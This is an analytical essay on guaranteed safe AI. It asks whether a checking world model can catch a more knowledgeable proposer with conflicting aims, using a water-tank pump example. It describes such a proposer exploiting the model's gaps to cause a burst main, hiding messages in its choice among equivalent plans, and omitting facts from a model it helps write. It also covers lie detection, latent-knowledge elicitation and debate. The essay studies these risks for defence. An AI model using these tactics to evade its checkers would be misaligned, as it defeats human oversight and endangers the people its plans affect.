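For the proposer that only maximises the model's score, the odds of failure depend on how the false approvals are distributed across scores. If they are unrelated to the score, the top plan is as safe as any other. If they all lie among the top-scoring 1 per cent of plans, a proposer that chooses from that group fails about 1 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often as one that chooses from all plans at random. If whatever makes a plan unsafe also gives it the highest score, the proposer submits a false approval whenever there is one, which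 is about 63 per cent of the time. A proposer can therefore do a lot of harm by searching inside the model with no outside knowledge, as the controllers and planners in the previous section did.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when someone keeps optimising a measure that tracks their goal imperfectly. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the law's weak form, further optimisation does nothing for the goal, and in its strong form, it does damage. Which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If they are extremely rare, a plan's very high score probably reflects some real merit, but if they are more common, the highest scores are mostly due to errors. These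 results describe the limit of ever stronger optimisation, so they don't show how bad the best of 10,000 plans will be. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that safety specifications may need to be highly accurate when a system with strong planning abilities is working against them, and the same warning applies to the world model.

Results from systems that only maximise a score are a poor guide to a proposer that knows the model's errors and has conflicting aims. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied how real quality changes when an AI system optimises its score from a reward model, a network trained to judge its output. The paper treats active manipulation of the reward model as a separate category, adversarial Goodhart, and does not expect its results to capture it, because the systems it studied were not capable enough to try. It warns that its scaling laws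 may break down once systems are capable enough. The same caution should apply to the planning experiments in the previous section. Their failure rates come from planners that knew nothing beyond the model, so they can't be read as estimates for a proposer that knows more.

The proposer that shares the company's aims does better than chance with the same knowledge as the one that doesn't. It avoids the plans that the model wrongly approves, and it would presumably mention the leak as well. Extra knowledge makes the outcome depend far more on what the proposer wants, but it doesn't by itself make the proposer an adversary.

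Suppose the knowledge is imperfect, and both knowledgeable proposers recognise only nine false approvals in ten. The one that shares the company's aims avoids those it recognises and picks at random from the remaining plans, so it fails about once in 100,000 times, a tenth as often as a random choice would. The one that wants a false approval gets one about 59 per cent of the time. A company that doesn't know which of the two it has is therefore safer choosing a plan at random, unless it puts the probability of conflicting aims below about one in 6,600. This comparison considers only safety, and a random schedule would waste a good deal of electricity. The company presumably wants a capable proposer for its good plans.

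More knowledge would fix the score-maximiser's mistakes, if it cared about the result, but would make the adversary more dangerous. Similarly, a participant in the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues isn't much worried about failures in which a system doesn't understand what is going on, and expects them to disappear as systems become able to automate research. This participant worries about cases in which the system in some sense knows what is going on and doesn't report it. Another participant replies that the distinction is often vague, which seems fair. For example, a proposer may have all the tank readings needed to detect a leak but never have put them together, and it isn't obvious whether it knows about the leak.

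### Plans that achieve something the model does not show

The company's original proposer, whose only goal is a low electricity bill, would submit the seven-hour stop whether or not it knew about the leak, because the leak doesn't change how much electricity the pump uses. Its knowledge would matter only if its goal depended on what actually happens in the town.

The proposer's extra knowledge changes the kind of failure as well as the odds. A search that relies only on the model selects plans by their predicted results, so it tends to find errors that make a plan look better than it is. Those plans then fall short of the prediction, as when a tank runs low or a robot doesn't reach the door. Effects that the model leaves out don't influence this search, but a proposer that knows about them can choose plans that produce them.

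Suppose the checking model tracks only the volume of water, and 1,024 schedules all have the same lowest level, 220 cubic metres. The model gives a search no basis for choosing among them. But they differ in when the pump starts, and a sudden start at the wrong moment can send a pressure surge through the pipes and burst an old main. A proposer that understands pipes and wants a burst main can choose a schedule that causes one. That schedule's score is not inflated, and until the main bursts, the tank will behave just as the model predicted. A proposer that shares the company's aims could instead choose the schedule with the gentlest start.

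The choice among equivalent plans can also carry a message. Picking one of 1,024 schedules conveys ten bits of information, enough for two letters of the alphabet, and a detailed engineering design can convey far more. In the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender of the approach warns that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in details of a design that are irrelevant to the proof. The defender expects to reduce the risk to an acceptable level with training that penalises needless complexity and heavily biased choices among equally complex designs. Penalising biased choices amounts to keeping C small. A critic in the same discussion objects that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and that blocking one route gives no assurance about the others. The critic has a point, since a penalty on complexity would not prevent a simple schedule with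 a badly timed pump start.

In software, the effect that the model misses can be the whole purpose of the plan. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a post that explains Dalrymple's proposal, imagines a screen that shows which program is running on a computer. A plan might use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers haven't discovered, to tamper with what the screen shows. The commenter asks whether the formal world model would have to include every possible zero-day to catch such a plan. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-based world models that check an AI agent's actions, lists missing knowledge as one cause of misprediction.

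A search can also find a harmful plan without knowing that it is harmful. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and sufficiently rich space of options is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies, so a blind search could pick one if it happened to score well. But if the scoring doesn't favour it, a plan that bursts a main without the checking model predicting it is only one of 1,024 schedules the search could pick, whereas a proposer that knows about the surge can submit that plan on the first night.

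## Whether the checking model must predict as well as the proposer

The schedule that bursts a main would fail the check if the checking model included pressure surges. So one way to remove the proposer's knowledge advantage is to build a checking model that predicts everything the proposer can. Some critics of guaranteed safe AI think the approach requires roughly such a model, and that nobody will manage to build one. Its defenders reply that a model that predicts much less is enough.

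### What a proof can supply and what it can't

A proposer may be ahead of the checker because it computes more or because it knows more facts, and proofs help only when the gap is in computation. Suppose the water company wants a pump schedule for a whole week. The pump can be on or off in each of 168 hours, which allows 2^168 schedules, or about 4 × 10^50. That is too many to try, so finding a cheap one that keeps the reserve takes a clever search method. Confirming that a particular schedule keeps the reserve takes only 168 small sums, so the checker can do far less computation than the proposer and still check its work.

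When the safety of a plan is harder to see, the proposer can attach a proof certificate, a proof that spells out every step so that each follows by a fixed rule from the premises or earlier steps. The verifier only has to check each step in turn. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper that named guaranteed safe AI, calls this "a simple and cheap operation" in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

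Some true claims have no known short certificate, but an interactive proof can sometimes be used instead. The verifier asks random questions that the prover is very unlikely to keep answering correctly unless the claim is true. Suppose the company has two unlabelled maps of pipe networks, and the proposer claims that the networks are different, meaning that no way of matching up the junctions turns one map into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick a map, redraws it with the junctions shuffled, and asks the proposer which map it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough proposer always answers correctly. If they are the same, the redrawn map fits both equally well, so the proposer can only guess. Its probability of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

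The verifier never had to compare the networks itself. Around 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can use this method to settle any question that a computer can answer with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computer would take.

But both maps may omit a pipe that workmen laid last year, so the exchange can only establish facts about the maps, not about what is in the ground. A proof certificate has the same limit, which is why the seven-hour stop could pass with a correct proof.

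An honest proposer faces this limit too. The premises of the company's model don't imply that a main is leaking, so the proposer can't prove the leak in that model and would have to persuade somebody to change the premises.

### The dispute over how much the model has to predict

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a critic thinks it very likely that nobody could build, by hand, an interpretable world model "as smart as our AI", even with vast amounts of AI labour. A defender answers that nobody has to, because the model needs to be good only at predicting the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for the outputs that the AI system may produce.

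The defender points out that engineers already work this way. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without a complete model of the people who use it. A programmer can prove that a program will finish within a set time and amount of memory without predicting what users will type into it. An engineer can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The defender expects that specifications such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" or "the AI will never tamper with this sensor" can be proved in the same way.

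The critic replies that predicting a few variables may be as hard as predicting everything, because anything may influence them. The critic compares the defender's proposal to building a language model that only has to predict scientific papers in lower case. Ignoring capitals hardly makes the task easier, since predicting the next word still requires knowledge of the science.

The critic also doesn't think a world model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would be useful for checking anything, even if somebody could by magic read everything in it. The critic thinks a useful model would have to be smarter than that or have "a wildly different capability profile".

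The defender accepts the second possibility. A checking model needs abilities that are "narrow but deep", whereas GPT-3's are wide but shallow. The defender's example is a detailed model of the human body that could prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model, but the defender thinks people could plausibly create one with AI tools before very long. It could check the work of an AI system that develops drugs, even if that system had a lot of knowledge the model lacked.

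The defender concedes that some complex safety properties would probably require a very smart model, and the critic accepts that ordinary tools can already check some outputs, for example to see whether code leaks secrets. They disagree about whether many cases fall in between, where ordinary tools fail but a model much weaker than the proposer succeeds.

### Which specifications need little prediction

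The critic's comparison with lower-case text is weaker than it looks, because it concerns exact prediction. The company would need to know about the weather, the football on television and the state of every pipe to predict the tank's exact level at five o'clock, but it can guarantee a minimum level with only a limit on how fast water can leave. Similarly, a bridge engineer works out the heaviest load that could fit on the deck, so she doesn't need to predict which lorries will cross on a given day.

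The limit has to be true, though, and the leak made the limit of forty cubic metres an hour false. A limit that doesn't depend on the town would be safer. If the tank's outlet pipe can carry at most 90 cubic metres an hour, the pump can stop for three hours and leave at least 230 cubic metres in the tank, however much water leaks further down the line. The company can rely on this without knowing about leaks in the town, but it gives up four of the seven hours. If it insists on all seven, somebody has to predict how much water the town will lose, and the proposer may be better at that.

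The range of outputs the proposer can produce matters even more than the list of variables. Under the rule against tampering with a sensor, a proposer that can only switch a pump on and off has few ways to affect the sensor. If it also writes instructions for the maintenance staff, it can tell someone to take the sensor away for cleaning, and the checking model has to predict how the staff will respond. In another discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender suggests robots that install solar panels without harming animals or doing irreversible damage to buildings, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. The script is meant to keep human psychology out of the problem as far as possible.

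| Specification | What can affect the result | Must the checking model match the proposer? |
|---|---|---|
| A program never uses more than a set amount of memory | The program's own instructions and the size of its input | No |
| The tank keeps its reserve, and the proposer controls only the pump | Pumping and outflow | No, if the model has a true limit on outflow |
| A new drug does no harm when swallowed | Most of human biology | Probably, within human biology |
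| Advice to the public harms nobody | Almost anything people might do | Yes, or the check has to reject nearly all advice |

The defender is right about the first two rows, and the critic is right about the last. A world model adds least in the easy cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification concerning only a system's inputs and outputs doesn't need a world model, but most useful specifications concern outcomes.

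The drug model is harder to judge. The defender is surely right that it could leave out law, football and most of the other things the proposer knows. But an AI system that designs drugs is likely to be furthest ahead of people in the field that the model covers. It might have worked out that a compound is harmless alone but damages the liver when the patient also takes a common painkiller. Matching the proposer in one field is much easier than matching it in everything, so a model of the body may well be worth building. However, the model would still have to match the proposer in the field where the proposer's advantage is most dangerous.

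### What the chess example shows

The defender's best illustration of a weak checker and a strong proposer is a chess program. Suppose its developers want to be sure that no opponent can beat it in n moves or fewer. They could have testers play against it many times, looking for ways to win, and train the program against whatever they found. But it could still lose to a strategy the testers hadn't thought of.

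Alternatively, they could train a second network to predict which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. (They could also write the rules by hand, but the defender sets this aside for the sake of argument.) They could measure how often this network is wrong, then use it to verify that no sequence of opposing moves beats the program within n moves. The defender thinks this gives a much stronger guarantee than testing, and its assumptions would be much easier to audit.

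This works because the rules of a game are much simpler than the ways of playing it. In a game with 20 positions and three possible moves in each, a model of the rules must learn 60 facts, one for the result of each move. But a player can combine its choices in 3^20 ways, or about 3.5 billion. Adding one more position adds three facts and triples the number of ways to play. The rules also stay the same in unfamiliar positions, so a model that has learned how a knight moves will still move it correctly in a position where the player may fail because it met nothing similar in training.

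A beginner who knows the rules can predict the result of any single move as accurately as the world champion can, so the champion's advantage is in computation. Computation also limits the checker. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each time, the checker must consider about 24 million lines of play over five opposing moves and 590 trillion over ten, unless it finds an argument that covers many lines at once. Chess is therefore good evidence that a proposer can be far more skilled than its checker without a knowledge advantage, but poor evidence about proposers that have one.

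A learned model of the rules could also bring the knowledge advantage back. Suppose the network never learned the en passant capture, which a pawn may make only on the move right after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares past it. In most positions nobody can capture en passant, so the network would still do very well on a random sample. But a chess program that knew about the gap and was trying to lose could pass the check with play that loses to an en passant capture. The defender acknowledges that the program "might be targeting these errors" and suggests shutting the program down if the network ever makes a wrong prediction during play.

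If the specification is that nobody can win within n moves, the check doesn't have to predict the opponent, because it covers every legal move the opponent could make. The defender claims that people could write a perfect model of chess by hand, "excluding the opponent, of course", and that exception doesn't matter for this specification. But if the developers instead require that the program win half its games against members of a particular club, or that beginners enjoy playing it, the model has to predict people. A program that has studied thousands of the members' games may well predict them better than the model does.

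People's behavior causes a similar problem. An opponent in a real tournament can get help from a computer, distract the operator or unplug the machine, and none of these is a move under the rules of chess. The developers could try to check a plan against everything people might do, as the check does with legal moves, but no rulebook lists all those actions. If they allow for any action, hardly any plan passes. In the company's model, if the town might draw unlimited water, it could empty the tank under every schedule. The company therefore has to assume some limit on what people will do, and choosing that limit is a prediction.

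The defender also intends the model only for situations that are in some sense within the range of its training data. This is a mild restriction in chess, where the same few rules govern every position. But in a water network or a human body, an unusual plan may set off processes that were never active in the data. A strongly superhuman proposer would presumably submit many unusual plans, and people would want it largely for those plans.

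### Whether a dangerous AI proves that a good model is possible

The 2024 paper that defined guaranteed safe AI also gives a general argument that accurate enough models are possible. An AI system that can reliably carry out a dangerous plan must be able to predict what the plan will do. So either a sufficiently accurate model of the relevant part of the world is possible, or no AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, in which case there is less to guard against.

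This is a fair reply to critics who say that the world is too complicated to predict. They can't easily also hold that a superhuman system would foresee the effects of its plans.

But the accurate model may exist only inside the proposer, as billions of numbers that nobody can read. A company with a dangerous proposer and no readable model of its own would then satisfy the argument and be no safer. Extracting that knowledge from a trained system is a separate problem. One approach is to train a black box on raw sensory data and then extract the important variables from it, but the defender in the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues "would not be very optimistic about that working." The defender prefers to have people and language models write the world model, or to train a network to predict the important variables directly. Either could work, but the existence of a capable proposer is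 no evidence that it will.

The proposer's model might also be unsuited to checking. A proposer can carry out a dangerous plan reliably if it predicts that plan's effects well, but the checking model has to be right about every plan it approves. Even a checker with all of the proposer's knowledge could therefore approve dangerous plans that the proposer had never considered. Sharing that knowledge would at least remove this proposer's advantage, which is the more urgent problem.

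Reliable success also doesn't always require much prediction. A driver can stay in lane through gusting wind without forecasting the gusts, by correcting each time the car drifts. A proposer that observes and corrects as it goes could carry out a harmful plan in the same way, though a verifier would have to approve its whole method of correction in advance. Some dangerous plans are also unlikely to succeed, but a town would still want the check to reject a plan with a one in ten chance of wrecking its water supply.

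### Which parts of the physical world suit the approach

Andrew Dickson has argued that proofs about AI systems will always concern severely simplified models of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson adds that a model of a physical system would need very detailed data about its starting state, and he expects any guarantees to cover only short periods at best.

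Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs statements about the world that are true, but they don't have to be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can often omit fine detail and parts of the starting state. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. Three extra springs in the simulation approximated the rubber well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann grants that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. The robot therefore shows that a crude model can support good play, but a safety guarantee would also need to cover the rare shots on which the springs behave differently from rubber.

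Ammann accepts much of Dickson's point about scope. The approach suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences soon become large ones. Her examples include electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. She doesn't think it promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It is also less suitable where the result depends on what individual people do. Large groups are easier because their members' differences tend to average out, so a town's demand for water is more predictable than one household's.

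The water company is a good candidate on these criteria, since hydraulics is a mature science and the tank isn't chaotic. The leak is still a problem because it is a missing fact, which knowing the science doesn't supply.

Ammann and Dickson also disagree about biology. According to Ammann, Dickson thinks nobody can predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating an entire human body at the level of molecules. Ammann answers that it is easier to guarantee that a virus won't infect people. It would be enough to model each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, one pair at a time, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into the cell, the virus isn't virulent. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and Ammann says it is too hard for current capabilities.

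Modeling a patch of membrane instead of a whole body makes the task much simpler, and the defender's case for narrow, deep models depends on finding more simplifications like it. But a biologist could still exploit gaps in the easier question. The influenza virus attaches to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that took the word "protein" in the question literally might miss it. Some viruses infect only bacteria but carry genes for toxins, which is how the cholera bacterium got its main toxin. Such a virus could pass a perfect test of whether it enters human cells and still lead to serious illness.

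Omohundro avoids the prediction. In his version, a biosafety board lists the permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper prevents the synthesis machine from making anything else. The gatekeeper's model needs to include the machine and the ways an adversary might physically interfere with it, but no biology. A proposer that knows far more biology than the gatekeeper gains little, unless the board has listed something harmful. But the board must judge each new sequence before the machine can make it, so for any new medicine the knowledge gap reappears between the proposer and the board.

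A commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the original paper, complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI present it as an approach for "well-understood closed domains" when they discuss feasibility, but as what current and near-future AI systems need when they discuss importance. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a model of human psychology that reliably covers everything people might do, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems were confined to tasks that a verifier could handle. Ammann gives no figure for that share, but argues that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing software, power grids and water supplies would be valuable even if the approach went no further. That seems right, although it makes the approach more a way to protect particular systems from AI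 than a way to use everything a superhuman proposer could offer.

Ammann also limits the approach to proposers that cannot yet discover new physical principles by computation alone and exploit them. This assumption excludes the largest knowledge advantage, but a proposer well below that limit could still know about the toxin gene or the leak.

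## Giving the checker what the proposer knows

If no safe limit is cheap enough to rely on, the water company needs a checking model that contains more of what the proposer knows. Sometimes it can measure what the model is missing. A flow meter on each main would reveal the leak without anyone having to trust the proposer. But someone has to think of measuring the right quantity first, and a proposer that looks for weak points can find one that no meter covers. The company could instead try to extract the proposer's knowledge directly, train a second system that knows as much but has no goals, or have AI systems debate in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

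### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, posed the best-known version of the problem of reading out what the proposer knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that holds a diamond and is full of machinery and sensors, including a camera. An AI system runs the machinery using a predictor, a network that takes recent camera images and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for action sequences whose predicted video looks good to people.

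Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, so that the predicted video still shows the diamond on its pedestal and people approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation, since the camera's image depends on it. Information that the network uses to predict but doesn't output is called latent knowledge.

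Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers honestly that the diamond is no longer on the pedestal, people can reject the plan without finding out how the thief did it.

This would help the water company a good deal, because it wouldn't have to suspect a leak. It could ask whether the tank will really hold 200 cubic metres at five o'clock, and reject the plan despite the proof if the answer was no. To repair the proof, someone would still have to find out why the answer was no and change the model.

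### Why labelled examples don't settle the matter

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people understand well enough to label. On those cases, a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, would do as well as a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
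|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crude photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| The system's plan leaves a fake that nobody could detect | No | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, so these cases can go into the training data, but they don't distinguish the two reporters. The third case would distinguish them, but people would label it wrongly. If any of these wrong labels get into the data, the human simulator reproduces them and scores better than the honest reporter.

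Christiano and colleagues try several ways to get better labels. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while the observer happens to check a few others and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct where the observer's would be wrong, so training on it penalises a reporter that imitates the observer. But it doesn't penalise a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred flaws, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody has discovered.

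AI assistants could teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, but object that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain to people why they fold that way. With the same amount of computation, the predictor could therefore continue to use knowledge that people can't learn from the assistants. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but it may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then they could use it to label only the video.

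All these objections are worst-case arguments, so they show only that training might produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural thing for a network to learn, but a company that wants a guarantee still has to rule out the human simulator.

Other proposals try to avoid relying on labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference in the predictor's computation.

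The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras. The method would learn why the predictor predicts that the cameras will show a diamond on ordinary days, and raise an alarm when it predicts this for a different reason. For the water company, an unusual but excellent schedule might set off the same alarm as a dangerous one.

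### What researchers have extracted from models since

Most recent experiments use facts the researchers already know, so that they can score the results. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave replies that fitted a user of a particular gender, and another gave hints about a secret word. A separate, smaller model then tried to guess the secret from what each elicitation technique produced. One of the most effective techniques was to write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Methods that examined the model's internal state also helped, but less.

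Similar methods work on models that weren't designed as tests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Chinese language models whose developers had made them evasive or untruthful on certain subjects. Three of the most capable had honesty scores below 30 per cent, and both techniques raised the scores notably. But the models could already put into words what they concealed, while a proposer that infers a leak from thousands of pressure readings may not be able to.

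Activation oracles come closer to the reporter in the vault. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations (the numbers that pass through its network as it runs) and answer questions about them. The oracles recovered facts that a model had learned in further training and that did not appear in the text it was reading.

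It is hard to know what such an answer is based on. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that alone. It then behaves much like the human simulator, which works from the video and ignores what the predictor knows. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that further training can also give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. The oracle could then miss exactly the information it was supposed to reveal.

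A simpler tool is the truth probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to tell whether a statement is true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and logical inferences. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. But the probes almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user, and on a test where the model had been told to play a dishonest person, scoring about 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the activations did contain the information. But the company has no labelled examples of the kind it most needs.

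*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a related failure in probes trained only on examples where the model is complying with a request for the truth. In those examples, the true answer is always also the requested answer, so the probe may learn to detect either one. If it learns to detect the requested answer, it may label true answers false and false answers true when the model is told to lie. The paper concludes that this failure doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth. It recommends adding labelled examples of deception, which again requires somebody to know when the model is deceiving them.

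The most demanding of these tests comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of test models, so they trained 13 new models that reason openly about a hidden fact and then deny it in their final answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, three detectors that don't read this reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when ordinary models lied on instruction, but they scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the new models. A detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the beliefs.

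Even a detector that scores 0.82 would make many mistakes. Suppose it is right 82 per cent of the time about lies and honest answers alike, and one answer in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 82 of the 100 lies and 1,782 of the 9,900 honest answers. Fewer than one in 20 of the flagged answers is a lie, and the detector misses 18 lies. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but they consider high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs "well out of reach" for current methods.

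*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) instead looks for a signal of whether a model knows the answer. It compares the model's activations when it denies knowing things it knows with its activations on questions nobody can answer. With a signal like this, the company might be able to tell that the proposer is withholding something about the tank, but not what it is withholding.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, change the training instead of the readout. They label each training example with how reliable its evaluator was, then use the model with a label for a better evaluator than any it was trained on. In their arithmetic test, the model judges a user's answer to a one-digit sum. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. With the label for an evaluator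 who can't be swayed, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, against 47.9 per cent after training without labels. The method failed in three of nine runs.

The result is encouraging for a small experiment, but it involved questions whose answers everyone knows, such as seven plus five. A model asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator of water plans might report the leak, or it might give the answer that people expect an ideal evaluator to want. The training examples wouldn't distinguish these two responses, just as labelled videos don't distinguish the two reporters.

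### An equally informed predictor without goals

The company could use a second system that has the same knowledge as the proposer and no reason to conceal it, instead of extracting that knowledge from the proposer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It is meant to understand the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely a plan is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

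For this to work, the predictor must be as strong as the proposer and have the same information. If the proposer has read the repair crew's messages, the predictor has to read them too. Its answers also have to be about the tank itself, but a system that learns from human writing could instead learn to predict what people would write about the tank, which would make it another human simulator. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by treating what people write as evidence to explain, but someone still has to identify which part of its theory corresponds to a leak.

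The critic in the online discussion of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues agrees that a good enough predictor would be extremely useful. If developers could make an equally smart but "de-agentified" copy of an AI system, they could use it to monitor the original, and hidden aims would no longer pose a substantial threat. But the critic doubts that a world model can be kept separate from an agent in practice, because a system that reasons well about the world has to be an agent in the way a person is when reasoning. Even pure prediction involves pursuing something, since a person working out why a tank is emptying has to decide which readings to compare and when to drop a theory.

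The defender replies that a model is unlikely to end up scheming unless its developers train it on a task that requires acting, or train it to model something that may itself scheme, such as a human being. The defender accepts that a guarantee would take more, perhaps an interpretable model or a theorem about how it learns. The exception for human beings is large, because a predictor for a town's water supply has to predict the town's people, and one that matches a superhuman proposer would presumably learn from a lot of human writing. Commenters on the Scientist AI paper have suggested that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might start to treat itself as one.

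The commenter raymond d objects that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and non-agents. The paper counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but does not count a classifier trained to assign accurate probabilities. Yet one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and always playing its top-rated move would make it a chess-playing AI.

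This objection seems stronger against the claim that a Scientist AI would stay harmless than against using one as a checker. Something that rates chess moves accurately can judge another player's moves well, even if it could also play well. The company would have more reason to worry if training had rewarded the predictor for what happened after people acted on its answers, because the predictor could then have learned to choose answers for their effects. Keeping such rewards out of training removes an obvious source of goals, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that good reasoning may itself require goals.

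### Arguing before a judge who knows less

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. The method relies on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. The water company could reward a rival system for finding faults in the proposer's plans, so the rival would gain by mentioning the leak.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater argued for one. Debaters could quote from the story, and a simple program marked the quotations that appeared in it. Language-model judges chose the right answer 48 per cent of the time without a debate and 76 per cent with one. Human judges improved from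 60 to 88 per cent.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), including mathematics, coding and logic. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. They also did better with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but debate's advantage over unaided judging was mixed on the other tasks.

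So debate does best where the judge lacks a fact, which is also the company's problem. But in both studies' reading tasks, the judges could trust the checked quotations from the story, and one debater always knew the right answer and argued for it. The repair crew's message could serve as such a quotation. If the proposer instead inferred the leak from a thousand slightly low pressure readings, there would be no short passage to quote. If the proposer is far ahead of every other system, there may also be no rival that knows about the leak, and a copy of the proposer with the same hidden aims might not mention it.

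Oversight also gets harder as the overseer falls further behind. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. They also analysed chains of oversight, in which each trusted model helps to check a somewhat stronger one. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, the most favourable of four games, but only 10.0 per cent of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. Success fell further against stronger systems. These estimates concern differences in general ability, so the company can't use them to predict how often a judge would miss one particular fact. Still, a success rate near one half in the most favourable game is poor support for a guarantee.

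Christiano and colleagues argue that debate would not solve the vault problem even if it worked as intended. At best, it would help people understand everything that AI systems can explain to them within the budget, but the predictor may know more than that.

### When the proposer helps to write the model

The easiest way to give the checking model the proposer's knowledge is to let the proposer help write that model. But a proposer that wants a false approval could then leave out whatever would prevent one, without writing anything false, and it would know exactly what it had left out. An auditor can test a rule that is in the model, such as how much water a pump delivers, but has nothing to test if a rule about pressure surges is missing.

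To test the proposer's candour, the company could ask it to list all the leaks in the network, without mentioning 20 that the company's crews have already found. If the proposer left out a tenth of all leaks at random, it would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of omitting at least one of the 20. But a proposer that could guess which leaks the crews had found would list all of those and omit only others. It would pass the test every time, just as the human simulator gets every labelled case right.

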